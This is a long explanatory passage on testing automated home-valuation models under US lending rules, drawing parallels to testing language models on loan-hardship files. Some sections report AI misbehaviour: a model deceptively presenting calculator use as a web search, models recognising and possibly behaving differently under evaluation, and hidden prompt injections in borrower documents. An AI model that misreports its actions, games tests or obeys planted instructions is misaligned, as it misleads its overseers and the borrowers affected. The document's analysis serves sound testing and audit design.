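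### What Appendix B adds

Regulators had already given fuller advice in Appendix B of the Federal Reserve's 2010 *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*. Much of it is about validation, which means checking that a model works well enough for the lender's purpose.

A lender choosing a model should ask how the vendor tested it, on how many homes and at what geographic level. The lender should also set its minimum standard before seeing any results. Otherwise a manager who likes a model's price or speed can look at the scores and pick a standard that the model meets.

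After choosing a model, the lender should set a minimum confidence score and list the situations in which it won't rely on the model. The regulators' examples include the aftermath of a natural disaster, an area or price range where the model has performed badly, and homes on unusual plots. A collateral evaluation must also address the home's actual condition, so a lender can't run an AVM and assume the condition is "average".

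Validation continues for as long as the lender uses the model. Validators must be independent of the model's developers and sales staff, and of the lender's loan production. They may come from an outside firm, but the lender cannot rely solely on the vendor's tests. Validators should compare the model's estimates with actual sale prices before those prices become available to the model. The lender should also check whether loans made using an AVM performed as well as similar loans for which it valued the property another way.

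At a minimum, the lender's procedures must specify the sample size, level of geographic analysis, testing frequency, reasons for a retest, performance measures and acceptable range of results. Appendix B specifies who should test and against what, but the lender chooses the numbers. The regulators wrote the appendix only for banks and credit unions. Independent mortgage companies must also comply with the AVM rule, and they may consult the appendix.

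### A test from start to finish

Much of the missing procedure is in *Best Practices in Automated Valuation Model (AVM) Validation* (2009), by the Collateral Assessment & Technologies Committee, an industry group that promoted AVMs. The paper is old, but its steps still make sense.

Suppose a lender uses an AVM to help approve 4,000 loans a year, most of them home equity loans. To test the AVM, the lender first defines the population, the set of loans that the results should describe. Few of the homes securing these loans will sell soon, so the lender can't wait for their sale prices. It counts its loans by area, property type and price, and looks for current sales in the same proportions.

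A computer then picks sales at random from all those that qualify. If loan officers or the vendor picked them, the sample would probably include too many ordinary suburban houses and too few unusual ones. The committee also advises against cleaning up the addresses before sending them to the vendor. In daily use the vendor receives addresses as loan officers type them, so a cleaned list would make the hit rate look too high.

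The hardest part is getting the estimates before the vendors can learn the sale prices. The committee prefers homes with a signed contract whose sale hasn't closed, because those prices aren't yet in public records. The lender sends out the addresses without the prices and asks for estimates within three to five days. AVMetrics allows 48 hours. If one vendor knew a home's price, the lender should drop that home for every vendor so that all the models are tested on the same homes. But a home under contract has usually been on the market, so the vendors may know its asking price. The committee was aware of this risk, and AVMetrics has since changed its method to keep asking prices from influencing the models' estimates. A lender can avoid the problem by storing estimates before homes are listed.

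When the sales close, the lender compares the prices with the estimates and breaks the results down by area and price. Suppose it set a minimum within-10% rate of 75% and obtained these results (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Sales | Within 10% | More than 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, under $500,000 | 700 | 86% | 6% |
| Suburban, $500,000 or more | 300 | 79% | 10% |
| Rural | 200 | 61% | 22% |
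| All | 1,200 | 80% | 10% |

The model passes overall but fails in the rural group, where more than one estimate in five is over 10% too high. The regulators single out a tendency to overvalue as "tail risk" and advise lenders to limit their exposure to it. This lender might keep the model for cheaper suburban homes, require a higher confidence score for expensive ones and order appraisals for rural loans.

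The committee wants lenders to repeat the test at least once a year, ideally twice, and to review reports from everyday use every month. If the model does worse in everyday use than in the test, prices may have leaked into the test, or the vendor may have taken extra care over the test list. The committee therefore wants vendors to sign an agreement to value test homes exactly as they value homes in everyday use.

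### Testing a cascade

Many lenders use a cascade, a set of rules that chooses among several AVMs. Typically the lender ranks the models for each county and tries the first one. If that model returns no value, or a confidence score below the lender's minimum, the system tries the next. Mercury Network's *OptiVal AVM Validation* describes continuous tests of 21 AVMs, nine of which lenders can buy for use in a cascade. AVMetrics sells rankings by area, property type and price. In 2021 it urged the FHFA to have Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopt such a ranking instead of each relying on a single AVM.

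Under Appendix B, a lender with several AVMs should validate each one and understand how combining them affects accuracy. The industry committee also recommends testing the whole cascade separately. This is sound advice because the second model receives only the homes that the first model couldn't value with enough confidence, and those homes tend to be harder for any model.

Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 homes. Model A gives an acceptable estimate for 700 of them, and 90% of those estimates are within 10% of the price. Model B values all 1,000 homes with a within-10% rate of 80%. From these separate results the lender might expect the cascade to achieve:

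0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% = 87%

But B's 80% is an average over easy and hard homes. If its rate is only 60% on the 300 homes that A leaves over, the cascade achieves:

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 81%

Both models passed their own tests, and the lender would still have overestimated the accuracy of its system by six points.

A fixed order also helps to prevent "value shopping", in which someone runs several models and keeps the figure they like. Suppose three models have no bias, independent errors and a standard deviation of 8%. The highest of their three estimates will be nearly 7% too high on average. The effect is smaller with real models because they share data and their errors are correlated, but the lender should still check that its software follows the approved order.

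### How many sales a test needs

The sample size depends on how precise the answer must be. To estimate a within-10% rate of about 80% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a lender needs:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 683 sales

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points takes 246 sales, while a margin of 1 point takes about 6,150. The number of loans the lender makes doesn't appear in the formula, so a small bank needs as many sales as a large one. Each area or price range the lender wants to judge separately needs its own sample.

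In the test above, the rural rate of 61% came from 200 sales and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate is very likely below the 75% minimum. A result of 72% would have been inconclusive, because the true rate could have been on either side of the minimum. The lender therefore needs to decide in advance both where to set the minimum and whether an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

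Comparing two groups takes far more data. Suppose the within-10% rate is 80% in one set of neighbourhoods and 78% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap (statisticians call this 80% power), the lender needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500 sales in each group

Detecting a gap of 80% against 70% would take only about 290 sales in each group. A lender with a few hundred sales can therefore find a large disparity but miss a modest one. A finding of "no significant difference" means little unless the lender states the smallest difference it could have detected.

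### Lenders with too few loans

In their comments on the rule, recorded in the Federal Register, small lenders raised this problem about tests for discrimination. One commenter said that most community banks would lack the volume to produce enough observations, and that even many larger institutions did too little mortgage lending to justify the cost. Another made the same point about small credit unions.

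The arithmetic supports them. A bank that makes 120 purchase loans a year would need almost six years to collect 683 sales, and by then the vendor would have changed the model. If a fifth of its borrowers belonged to the smaller of two groups, collecting 6,500 sales from that group would take about 270 years.

But the accuracy of an AVM doesn't depend on which bank made the loan, so the bank can test the model on any suitable sale in its area. This is the argument for pooled testing, in which one tester runs many models on a large set of sales and shares the results among lenders. Each quarter, AVMetrics sends all vendors the same list of 750,000 to 1.2 million test records. It told the agencies that outsourcing was the only practical option for all but the largest lenders, and proposed a certification scheme so that small lenders could buy a certified AVM. It also estimated that rigorous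 testing for discrimination would take a lender 100 to 400 hours a year, while the agencies' own estimate implied 13 to 18 hours. AVMetrics would profit from more outsourcing, but a bank that makes 120 loans a year could not realistically run tests this large on its own.

Pooling can't add sales in places where few homes are sold. In a county with 90 sales a year, a finding that 80% of estimates fall within 10% of the sale price has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the tester has every sale. AVMetrics considers 200 to 300 recent sales enough for a regional rate, which gives a margin of about 5 points. The industry committee allows testers to combine neighbouring counties, but the combined figure is useful only if the counties have similar homes.

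A pooled test also can't show how a particular bank uses the model. The bank has to examine its own files for that, which would be a sensible reading of "reviews" in the rule. Even a very small lender could draw 59 files at random and check whether staff entered the right address, respected the minimum confidence score and considered the home's condition. If 5% of all files had a fault, the chance of drawing 59 without one would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A clean sample would therefore give the bank 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its files have a fault.

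### Benchmarks and real files

People who test general-purpose AI mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to every model. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but the tasks may look nothing like a particular deployer's work. In the hardship case, the lender needs to know how a language model handles letters from the lender's own borrowers. The closest equivalent to a random sample of loans is a random sample from the lender's use logs, the records of real requests and the model's answers.

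Real cases are hard to score. *K-Bench* (2026) compares its approach with that of another benchmark, RealClawBench, which consists of 281 tasks rebuilt from real sessions between programmers and AI agents. RealClawBench scores tasks automatically, so it includes only those whose answers a program can check. K-Bench keeps the real requests as they are and has judges do the scoring. A lender reviewing recommendations on loan modifications would have to use K-Bench's approach, because no program can check whether a borrower deserved a modification. If the lender kept only the files with an obvious answer, it would exclude the borderline borrowers, for whom the recommendation matters most.

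OpenAI has tried a method close to a good AVM test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted several kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and compared them with the rates after release. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories.

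The method was less impressive at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of its 20 category forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change. The worst error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect that their largest errors arose mainly because they had generated the test replies through a different technical pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since corrected this. OpenAI could discover the error because it had made a numerical forecast and checked it. A lender could do the same by running a new model on last quarter's hardship files, using the results to forecast the refusal rate, and comparing that forecast with the rate after launch.

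Random samples often miss rare failures. If a reviewer reads 300 recommendations and finds no invented income figure, the true rate could still be 1%. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Evaluators still need to write difficult test cases by hand for the failures they fear most.

### Changed versions and repeated runs

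Appendix B's advice to set criteria for a retest matters even more for a language model. The developer may replace the model, and the lender may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions that tell the model how to read a file). Either change can alter the recommendations, so either should trigger a new test. Regularly scheduled tests are useful too. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the instructions may explain part of the variation. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that performance also varies with the time of day and the day of the week, so a lender should spread each test across different times and days.

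A retest needs far fewer files if the lender runs both versions on the same ones. Suppose the old version recommends modification for 200 of 500 borrowers and the new version for 180, a fall from 40% to 36%. With separate samples, the lender would need about 2,300 files for each version to detect such a fall reliably. With the same 500 files, the lender can compare the two versions' recommendations for each borrower. If 30 changed from approval to refusal and 10 changed the other way, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 400 tests.

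Some recommendations would change even if the lender altered nothing. An AVM normally returns the same value for the same data, but a language model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't always make the output repeatable. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes five identical runs in which Claude models searched ten medical notes for personal information at temperature zero. One setup raised between 310 and 329 false alarms per run, a variation the study attributes to the hosting infrastructure.

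Some models' answers vary more between runs than others'. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked small models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and found that they typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Medium-sized models were much more consistent. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five models built to return a decision gave identical decisions when they received 50 questions twice, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that total scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs. But a total score can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and a change in a single answer could still affect a borrower.

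The lender should therefore run each sampled file several times and report how many files received mixed recommendations. Two runs are too few, because if the model recommends approving a file 90% of the time, two runs will produce mixed recommendations only 18% of the time, while ten runs will produce them 65% of the time. A file with mixed recommendations is a good candidate for an employee to decide without the model's recommendation.

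### Tests that a model can recognise

An AVM receives an address and some property data whether the loan is real or a test, so it can't distinguish the two, though its vendor might recognise a test list. A language model reads the whole file, including any sign that someone made it up, and may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

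*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier set of transcripts.

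OpenAI's study found a starker contrast, with GPT-5.2 classifying at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, the rate was much closer to that of ordinary use.

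These experiments asked models directly whether they were looking at a test, which doesn't show that a model would notice unprompted or act on the knowledge. But some models do notice. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. None of this evidence concerns loan files, and a model may have no reason to treat a fictitious borrower differently, but a lender that tests only on invented files can't find out whether it does.

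The lender can keep the model from recognizing a test by sampling live decisions. The model handles every file as usual, and a computer later picks some at random for reviewers to read. Nothing in these files can reveal the test, because they are picked after the model has read them. Before launch there are no live decisions, so the lender has to use old files with the later notes removed. Some tests also need altered files, such as two versions of a letter that differ only in the quality of the English. The lender should make these from real letters, change as little as possible, and ask the model which files look like tests. If the model picks the altered files much more often than the untouched ones, results from the altered files may not apply to real borrowers.

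Live sampling finds mistakes only after they have reached borrowers. Suppose reviewers read 300 of 5,000 refusals and find that the model misread the borrower's income in 6 of them. The same error probably affected about 100 borrowers in all, so the lender has to correct those six and search the other 4,700 refusals for the rest.

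## Data manipulation and conflicts of interest

The AVM rule's second requirement is to "protect against the manipulation of data", and its third is to "seek to avoid conflicts of interest". The agencies defined neither phrase. In the Federal Register they suggested that discriminatory assumptions in a model could amount to data manipulation, but the usual worry is that someone who wants a particular value will change the data to get it.

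The words "seek to", which the agencies accidentally left out of the proposed rule, weaken the requirement to avoid conflicts of interest. If the rule said "avoid", a lender that knowingly left a conflict in place would arguably break it. Under "seek to avoid", the lender can comply by genuinely trying to remove the conflict. Some conflicts will always remain, because the lender that profits from a loan also chooses and pays for the valuation. The weaker wording is therefore more realistic, but it makes it harder for an examiner to object to a half-hearted control.

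### Pressure on appraisers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders and brokers often chose their own appraisers. A low appraisal could stop a loan and cost the loan officer or broker a commission, so appraisers who wanted more work had a reason to reach the value the loan needed. Kruger and Maturana's *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market* (2018), a study of residential mortgage-backed securities, reports that some 11,000 appraisers signed a petition about this pressure between 2000 and 2007. It also cites research that found appraisers received less repeat business when they valued a home below its contract price.

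In November 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, sued eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged appraisals for lenders, and its parent company, First American. Cuomo alleged that loan staff at Washington Mutual, a major client and one of the largest American mortgage lenders, had complained about low appraisals, and that eAppraiseIT had given in by using appraisers the staff had picked. The companies fought the case and settled in 2012. An intermediary meant to shield appraisers from loan staff can come under the same pressure itself if it depends on a large client.

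Cuomo also investigated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2008 they agreed to a Home Valuation Code of Conduct for the loans they bought. From May 2009, the code barred loan officers and brokers from choosing appraisers. Many lenders left the choice to appraisal management companies, the same kind of business as eAppraiseIT. Kruger and Maturana cite two studies that found less appraisal bias after the code took effect, but they also cite anecdotal reports that these companies press appraisers much as lenders had.

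The Dodd-Frank Act replaced the code with federal rules, which are now in Regulation Z, the main regulation on consumer lending. The rules forbid the people involved in a loan to coerce or bribe whoever values the home, and forbid the valuer to have a financial interest in the home or the loan. But they don't count an estimate produced solely by an automated model as a valuation. The AVM rule covers some of what they leave out, and the CFPB put its version in the same section of Regulation Z.

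### Using AVMs to detect inflated appraisals

Researchers later used AVMs to measure how far appraisers had inflated values, because a model's estimate didn't depend on what a loan officer wanted. In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) examined loans that private companies had packaged into securities without Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. They looked for inflated appraisals, unreported second mortgages, and owners who falsely claimed to live in the home. About 48% of the loans showed at least one of these, and loans with misreporting were 51% more likely to become delinquent. They classed 45% of loans as having overstated appraisals when the cutoff was 5% above the AVM's estimate, and 18% when it was 20% above.

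A count like this can't separate inflation from ordinary error. Appraisals and AVM estimates both miss the true value, so an honest appraisal will often be well above the AVM's figure. In Kruger and Maturana's data, the gaps between the two had a standard deviation of 23%. If neither method were biased and the gaps followed a bell curve, about 41% of appraisals would still exceed the AVM's estimate by more than 5%. Real gaps don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the 45% figure is weak evidence of inflation by itself. Demiroglu and James made this objection in *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting* (2016). They added that lenders reject some loans because of low appraisals, so the remaining loans would have high appraisals even if every appraiser were honest.

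Kruger and Maturana therefore looked at the average gap, in which random errors should cancel out. They used 5.93 million loans from 2001 to 2007 and an AVM that valued each home retroactively, using only data available when the lender made the loan. For each home they calculated:

gap = (appraisal − AVM estimate) ÷ average of the two

Dividing the difference between the appraisal and the AVM estimate by the AVM estimate alone would make unbiased appraisals look inflated. If one home has an appraisal of $220,000 and an AVM estimate of $180,000, and another has the figures reversed, this method gives differences of +22% and −18%, which average +2%. Dividing by the average of the two figures gives +20% and −20%, which cancel out.

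The gap averaged 4.7% across all the loans and was larger for refinancings (5.4%) than for purchases (3.6%). Appraisals exceeded the AVM's estimate 60% of the time.

The internal records of New Century, a large subprime lender, gave more direct evidence because they included contract prices. Among about 307,000 purchase loans, the appraisal was at or above the contract price 98% of the time and exactly equal to it 45% of the time. Independent estimates would have fallen both above and below the price. Professional standards required appraisers to analyse the contract price but forbade them to aim for it. A refinancing has no contract price, but 45% of New Century's refinancings had a loan-to-value ratio at an exact multiple of five, such as 80%.

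The low appraisals could still have been missing because lenders had rejected those loans, so Kruger and Maturana checked 300,000 purchase applications that New Century never funded. Almost none of the appraisals were below the price, and 70% matched it exactly. This is very hard to explain by honest error or lenders' rejection of loans with low appraisals.

The size of the bias is less certain than its existence, because estimating it requires an unbiased AVM. Kruger and Maturana left out about 10% of the AVM values because they were almost identical to the appraisals, which suggests that some appraisals had leaked into the AVM data. Including those values lowers the average gap for purchases from 3.6% to 2.8%. The published version, *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (2021), states more cautiously that appraisals were 5% higher than AVM valuations,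 whereas the earlier paper called them "biased upward".

Investors bore the cost of the gap between the appraisals and the AVM's estimates. Fewer than 23% of the loans had a reported loan-to-value ratio above 80%, but nearly half would have exceeded 80% under the AVM's estimates. Lenders charged higher interest on loans whose appraisals seemed to have been set to reach a target value, so they had priced in some of the risk. The investors who bought the securities received no extra return for that risk, and nobody showed them the AVM valuations.

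An AVM could expose inflated appraisals partly because lenders weren't using it as the main valuation. Once a lender approves loans based on an AVM's estimate, anyone who would have pressured an appraiser has a reason to influence that estimate instead.

### Changing the data behind an estimate

The most direct way to manipulate an estimate is to change the property's data. The invented regression in the first section valued an 1,800-square-foot home at about $400,000. A borrower who wants a $340,000 loan would have a loan-to-value ratio of 85% and would usually need mortgage insurance. If a loan officer changes the floor area to 2,000 square feet, the estimate rises to about $434,000 and the ratio falls to 78%.

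The lender can have its software take property data from public records, limit who may edit the data, and keep the original entries. It can then run the AVM on both versions to see how much each edit changed the value. Honest edits will often raise the estimate too, because owners are more likely to mention an extension than a demolished garage. A better warning sign is a group of edited files with loan-to-value ratios just below 80%, or one loan officer whose edits raise values far more than those of colleagues with similar loans. In the New Century data, past appraisal bias predicted later bias for loan officers, brokers and appraisers, which supports monitoring individuals.

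*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* gives evidence that appraisers altered property data even after the reforms. It examines properties that the same appraiser described more than once between 2013 and 2017. Appraisers value a home by adjusting the prices of similar homes nearby. An appraiser valuing a 2,000-square-foot home might report that a neighbouring home of the same size, which sold for $400,000, has only 1,800 square feet. At an adjustment of $100 per square foot, the valuation rises from $400,000 to $420,000. The misreporting doesn't look random, because some appraisers appeared to understate the size of neighbouring homes when the contract price was above an AVM's estimate, which is when they most needed a higher valuation.

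A lender's edit log can't reveal false data that was already in the public records. Kruger and Maturana cite evidence that some buyers and sellers colluded to inflate recorded sale prices. For example, a seller could record a price of $330,000 for a home worth $300,000 and secretly return $30,000 to the buyer. If a lender lends 90% of the recorded price, the loan is $297,000, or 99% of what the home is worth. An AVM trained on that sale will also value the neighbours' homes too highly. A vendor can flag a single suspicious price, but several such sales on one street may look like a rising market.

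### Value shopping

A lender with several AVMs can also choose the highest estimate without manipulating any data. Under the 2010 guidelines, banks should not select a valuation tool solely because it gives the highest value. A lender can take the choice away from loan staff by fixing the order in which they use the models. To check that staff follow the order, the lender can find the loans for which someone ran three models and count how often staff used the highest estimate. If they aren't choosing models by their estimates, they should use the highest about a third of the time. If they used it for 160 of 300 loans instead of about 100, chance is not a plausible explanation.

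But someone still has to rank the models. If managers responsible for loan sales do it, they may favour one that tends to overvalue homes, and loan staff could then get inflated valuations while following the rules. The lender should therefore have people outside loan production rank the models by how far their estimates differ from sale prices.

Fixing the order in which a lender uses AVMs also doesn't stop it from getting an appraisal when the AVM's figure is too low. Suppose a home is worth 8% less than the loan requires, and an AVM and an appraisal have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 8%. Either valuation alone has a 16% chance of reaching the required figure. If the lender gets an appraisal whenever the AVM falls short, the chance that one of them will reach it is 29%.

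A ban on second valuations would be unfair to borrowers, who may know about a new kitchen that the records omit. The lender can instead record every valuation and require a written reason for using the higher one. Borrowers and loan staff will still rarely question an estimate that is too high. Reviewers can correct for this imbalance by ordering second valuations on a random sample of approved loans.

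### Who tests the vendor, and who pays the tester

A vendor that reports its own accuracy can choose the period, area and measure that make its model look best. One commenter on the AVM rule pointed out that lenders already send vendors questionnaires about testing and compliance, usually once or twice a year. These help lenders learn how a model works, but the vendor writes the answers. A blind test against sale prices, like the one described in the last section, is a much better control.

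Even a vendor that passes a blind test has a reason to please its customers. If lenders lose loans when estimates are low, some will prefer a vendor whose estimates run high, just as some preferred obliging appraisers. Take a model whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 8%. If the vendor raises every estimate by two percentage points, the results change as follows:

| | Before | After |
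|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the sale price | 79% | 77% |
| More than 10% too high | 11% | 16% |

A lender that looks only at the within-10% rate would hardly notice, which is another reason to count large overvaluations separately.

Hiring an outside tester creates another conflict if the tester depends on the companies it judges. Credit rating agencies had this problem before 2008, because the investment banks whose securities they rated were also their clients. The agencies often adjusted their standard models to produce higher ratings, according to the University of Texas article *Lending fraud could wreck economy again* (UT News, 2020). It cites a study which found that, without the adjustments, securities with the top rating, AAA, would have been rated BBB, barely investment grade. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies, had a detailed code on objectivity and independence,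 so a written policy isn't enough.

Changing who pays can help. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher, much as appraisers reported values that just reached the contract price. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

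A central fund for AVM tests could work similarly, with a second firm repeating tests. Repeating a test is easier in housing than in most fields because anyone with the stored estimates and the sale prices can recalculate the errors. But a tester paid by the fund could still receive a misleading list of homes, so the tester must also control the sample.

### Proposals for an independent body

Several commenters on the AVM rule wanted something more permanent than individual testing contracts, and asked the agencies to help create a standard-setting organisation. One suggested a membership of AVM providers, lenders, investors, mortgage insurers and consumer advocates, with regulators taking part. Another wanted an equivalent of the appraisers' professional code, with common definitions, minimum reporting requirements and required certifications.

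Several commenters also proposed a separate nonprofit organisation to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias. This separation is sensible because vendors who help write a standard shouldn't also decide whether their own models meet it. Supporters expected a shared tester to save lenders time and money. One opponent replied that the industry already had fair and transparent methods for testing and ranking models, and that small lenders could afford the tests.

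The agencies created neither organisation but let lenders work with such bodies, provided the lenders met their own obligations under the rule. The agencies also declined a request for a safe harbour that would have protected small lenders relying on a certified model, because the statute contains none. A lender that pays for a certificate therefore gets some evidence that it took care, but no immunity. This weakens demand for certification, particularly among the small lenders it was meant to help.

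A nonprofit tester would also need an income. If vendors paid for their own tests, the tester would depend on them as credit rating agencies depended on the investment banks whose securities they rated. A small flat charge on every AVM estimate that lenders order would be better, because the tester's income wouldn't fall when it failed a model. But federal regulators would probably need Congress to authorise a compulsory charge, and a voluntary one would let some lenders use the published results without paying.

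### Manipulating a language model

In the hardship case, the borrower supplies much of the data, and a document can contain instructions as well as facts. Someone could add a line in tiny white type to a hospital bill, telling the reader to recommend a loan modification. An employee wouldn't see it, but a language model might follow it. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. An AVM's field for floor area accepts only a number, so it can't contain such an instruction.

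A lender can remove invisible text before the model reads a file, and can plant hidden instructions in test files to see whether the model follows them. Neither step detects a visible exaggeration in a borrower's letter. To detect that, the lender has to compare the letter with pay slips and bank statements, some of which may also be false.

Employees can also shop for recommendations by rerunning the model, because a language model may give different answers to the same file. If the model recommends a modification in 30% of runs, an employee who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one such recommendation. An employee who wants to refuse the borrower can likewise rerun it until it recommends against a modification. The lender could instead require five runs and use the majority answer, which would recommend a modification only 16% of the time. The lender should also log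 every run and any change to the file or prompt, because an employee who is allowed to reword the question between runs can still steer the result.

### Who chooses, pays and informs AI auditors

The developers of the largest general-purpose models have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

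1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

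In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They must have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

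These deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. The company could then discuss the standards with the auditor and choose ones it expects to pass. Banks that follow the 2010 guidelines, by contrast, must set their minimum performance standard for an AVM before they see any results.

Having the auditor report to an independent board committee is a useful safeguard, similar to keeping appraisers away from loan staff. It lets the auditor bypass managers who want to release a model quickly. But the company still hires the auditor, and its directors have a duty to its shareholders. The signatories would match the Gujarat experiment more closely if they paid into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. The accord already commits the companies to meet regularly on safety standards, and they could arrange this at those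 meetings.

An AI auditor depends on the developer for information far more than an AVM tester does, which creates a problem beyond payment. An AVM tester can compare stored estimates with public sale prices, but someone auditing a language model may need records of private conversations, unreleased versions of the model and reports of past failures, all of which the developer holds. The developer can therefore influence an audit by being slow or selective with the evidence. The contract should state what the auditor may see, and the final report should list any request the company refused.

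None of the dated commitments under the accord requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. If only the board sees the report, a bank choosing a language model for hardship files can't learn whether the auditor found anything relevant to its use. Outsiders also can't tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one. Some findings need to stay private, such as instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. A company could withhold those and still let the auditor publish the scope of the work, the standards applied, the overall result and the problems left unfixed.

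## Who answers for the model: lender, vendor or developer

The AVM rule places no duties on the company that builds an AVM, though that company knows more about the model than any lender that buys its estimates. The rule applies to mortgage originators, meaning anyone who takes mortgage applications or negotiates terms for gain, and to secondary market issuers, which create mortgage-backed securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best-known issuers, but private issuers have the same duties.

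The statute is less clear than the rule about who is responsible. The U.S. Code's *Automated valuation models used to estimate collateral value for mortgage lending purposes* opens with "Automated valuation models shall adhere to quality control standards", without specifying who must ensure that they do. Several commenters wanted vendors to be responsible, because lenders don't control how vendors build their models. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that the statute applies to originators and issuers, and that lenders could get help from vendors as they do from other suppliers. The statutory definition supports this answer, since it covers only models that originators and issuers use, but this means the rule affects vendors only indirectly, through their customers.

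### Decisions the rule covers

A lender's responsibility for the model depends on whether it uses the estimate in a credit decision, which is a decision on whether and on what terms to originate, modify, terminate or otherwise change a mortgage. This includes decisions on assumptions, in which a buyer takes over the seller's mortgage, and on changes to a home equity line of credit, a loan that the owner can draw on as needed up to a limit.

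The home must be the borrower's principal dwelling and have no more than four units. A manufactured home counts even if it isn't fixed to land, but a holiday home doesn't. The loan can be for any purpose, so the rule applies when a baker borrows against her own house to buy ovens. One commenter thought Congress had meant only consumer loans, because the statute refers to a "consumer's principal dwelling". The agencies answered that those words limit the kind of home, not the purpose of the loan.

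Loan modifications caused more disagreement. Some commenters warned that the rule would raise costs for borrowers already in financial trouble, slow down their applications and push lenders towards appraisals, which cost more and take longer. Another commenter expected little effect because most modifications don't require a valuation. The agencies kept modifications in the rule, arguing that many lenders already had suitable controls. A better reason is that a borrower in arrears who gets a bad valuation usually has to deal with whoever holds the loan, whereas a new applicant can try another lender.

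For issuers, the rule covers appraisal waivers and any new valuation made while preparing or marketing a security. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for instance, guarantee payments to investors, so they have to buy defaulted loans out of the pools behind their securities. They sometimes modify these loans and resell them in new securities. The rule applies if they use an AVM to tell the new investors what the homes are worth.

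### Uses the rule leaves out

A lender may use an AVM to track the value of homes behind loans it has already made. The agencies excluded this portfolio monitoring from the rule because the lender has already made its credit decision and because covering it would raise costs. One commenter objected that the statutory definition is not limited to underwriting. A lender can also easily move from monitoring to a use the rule covers. Suppose a bank's monitoring shows that a home has fallen in value from $400,000 to $340,000. The rule does not apply if the bank only records the fall, but it does if the bank relies on the same estimate to freeze the owner's line of credit. A bank that might act on its monitoring would therefore do well to apply the rule's controls from the start.

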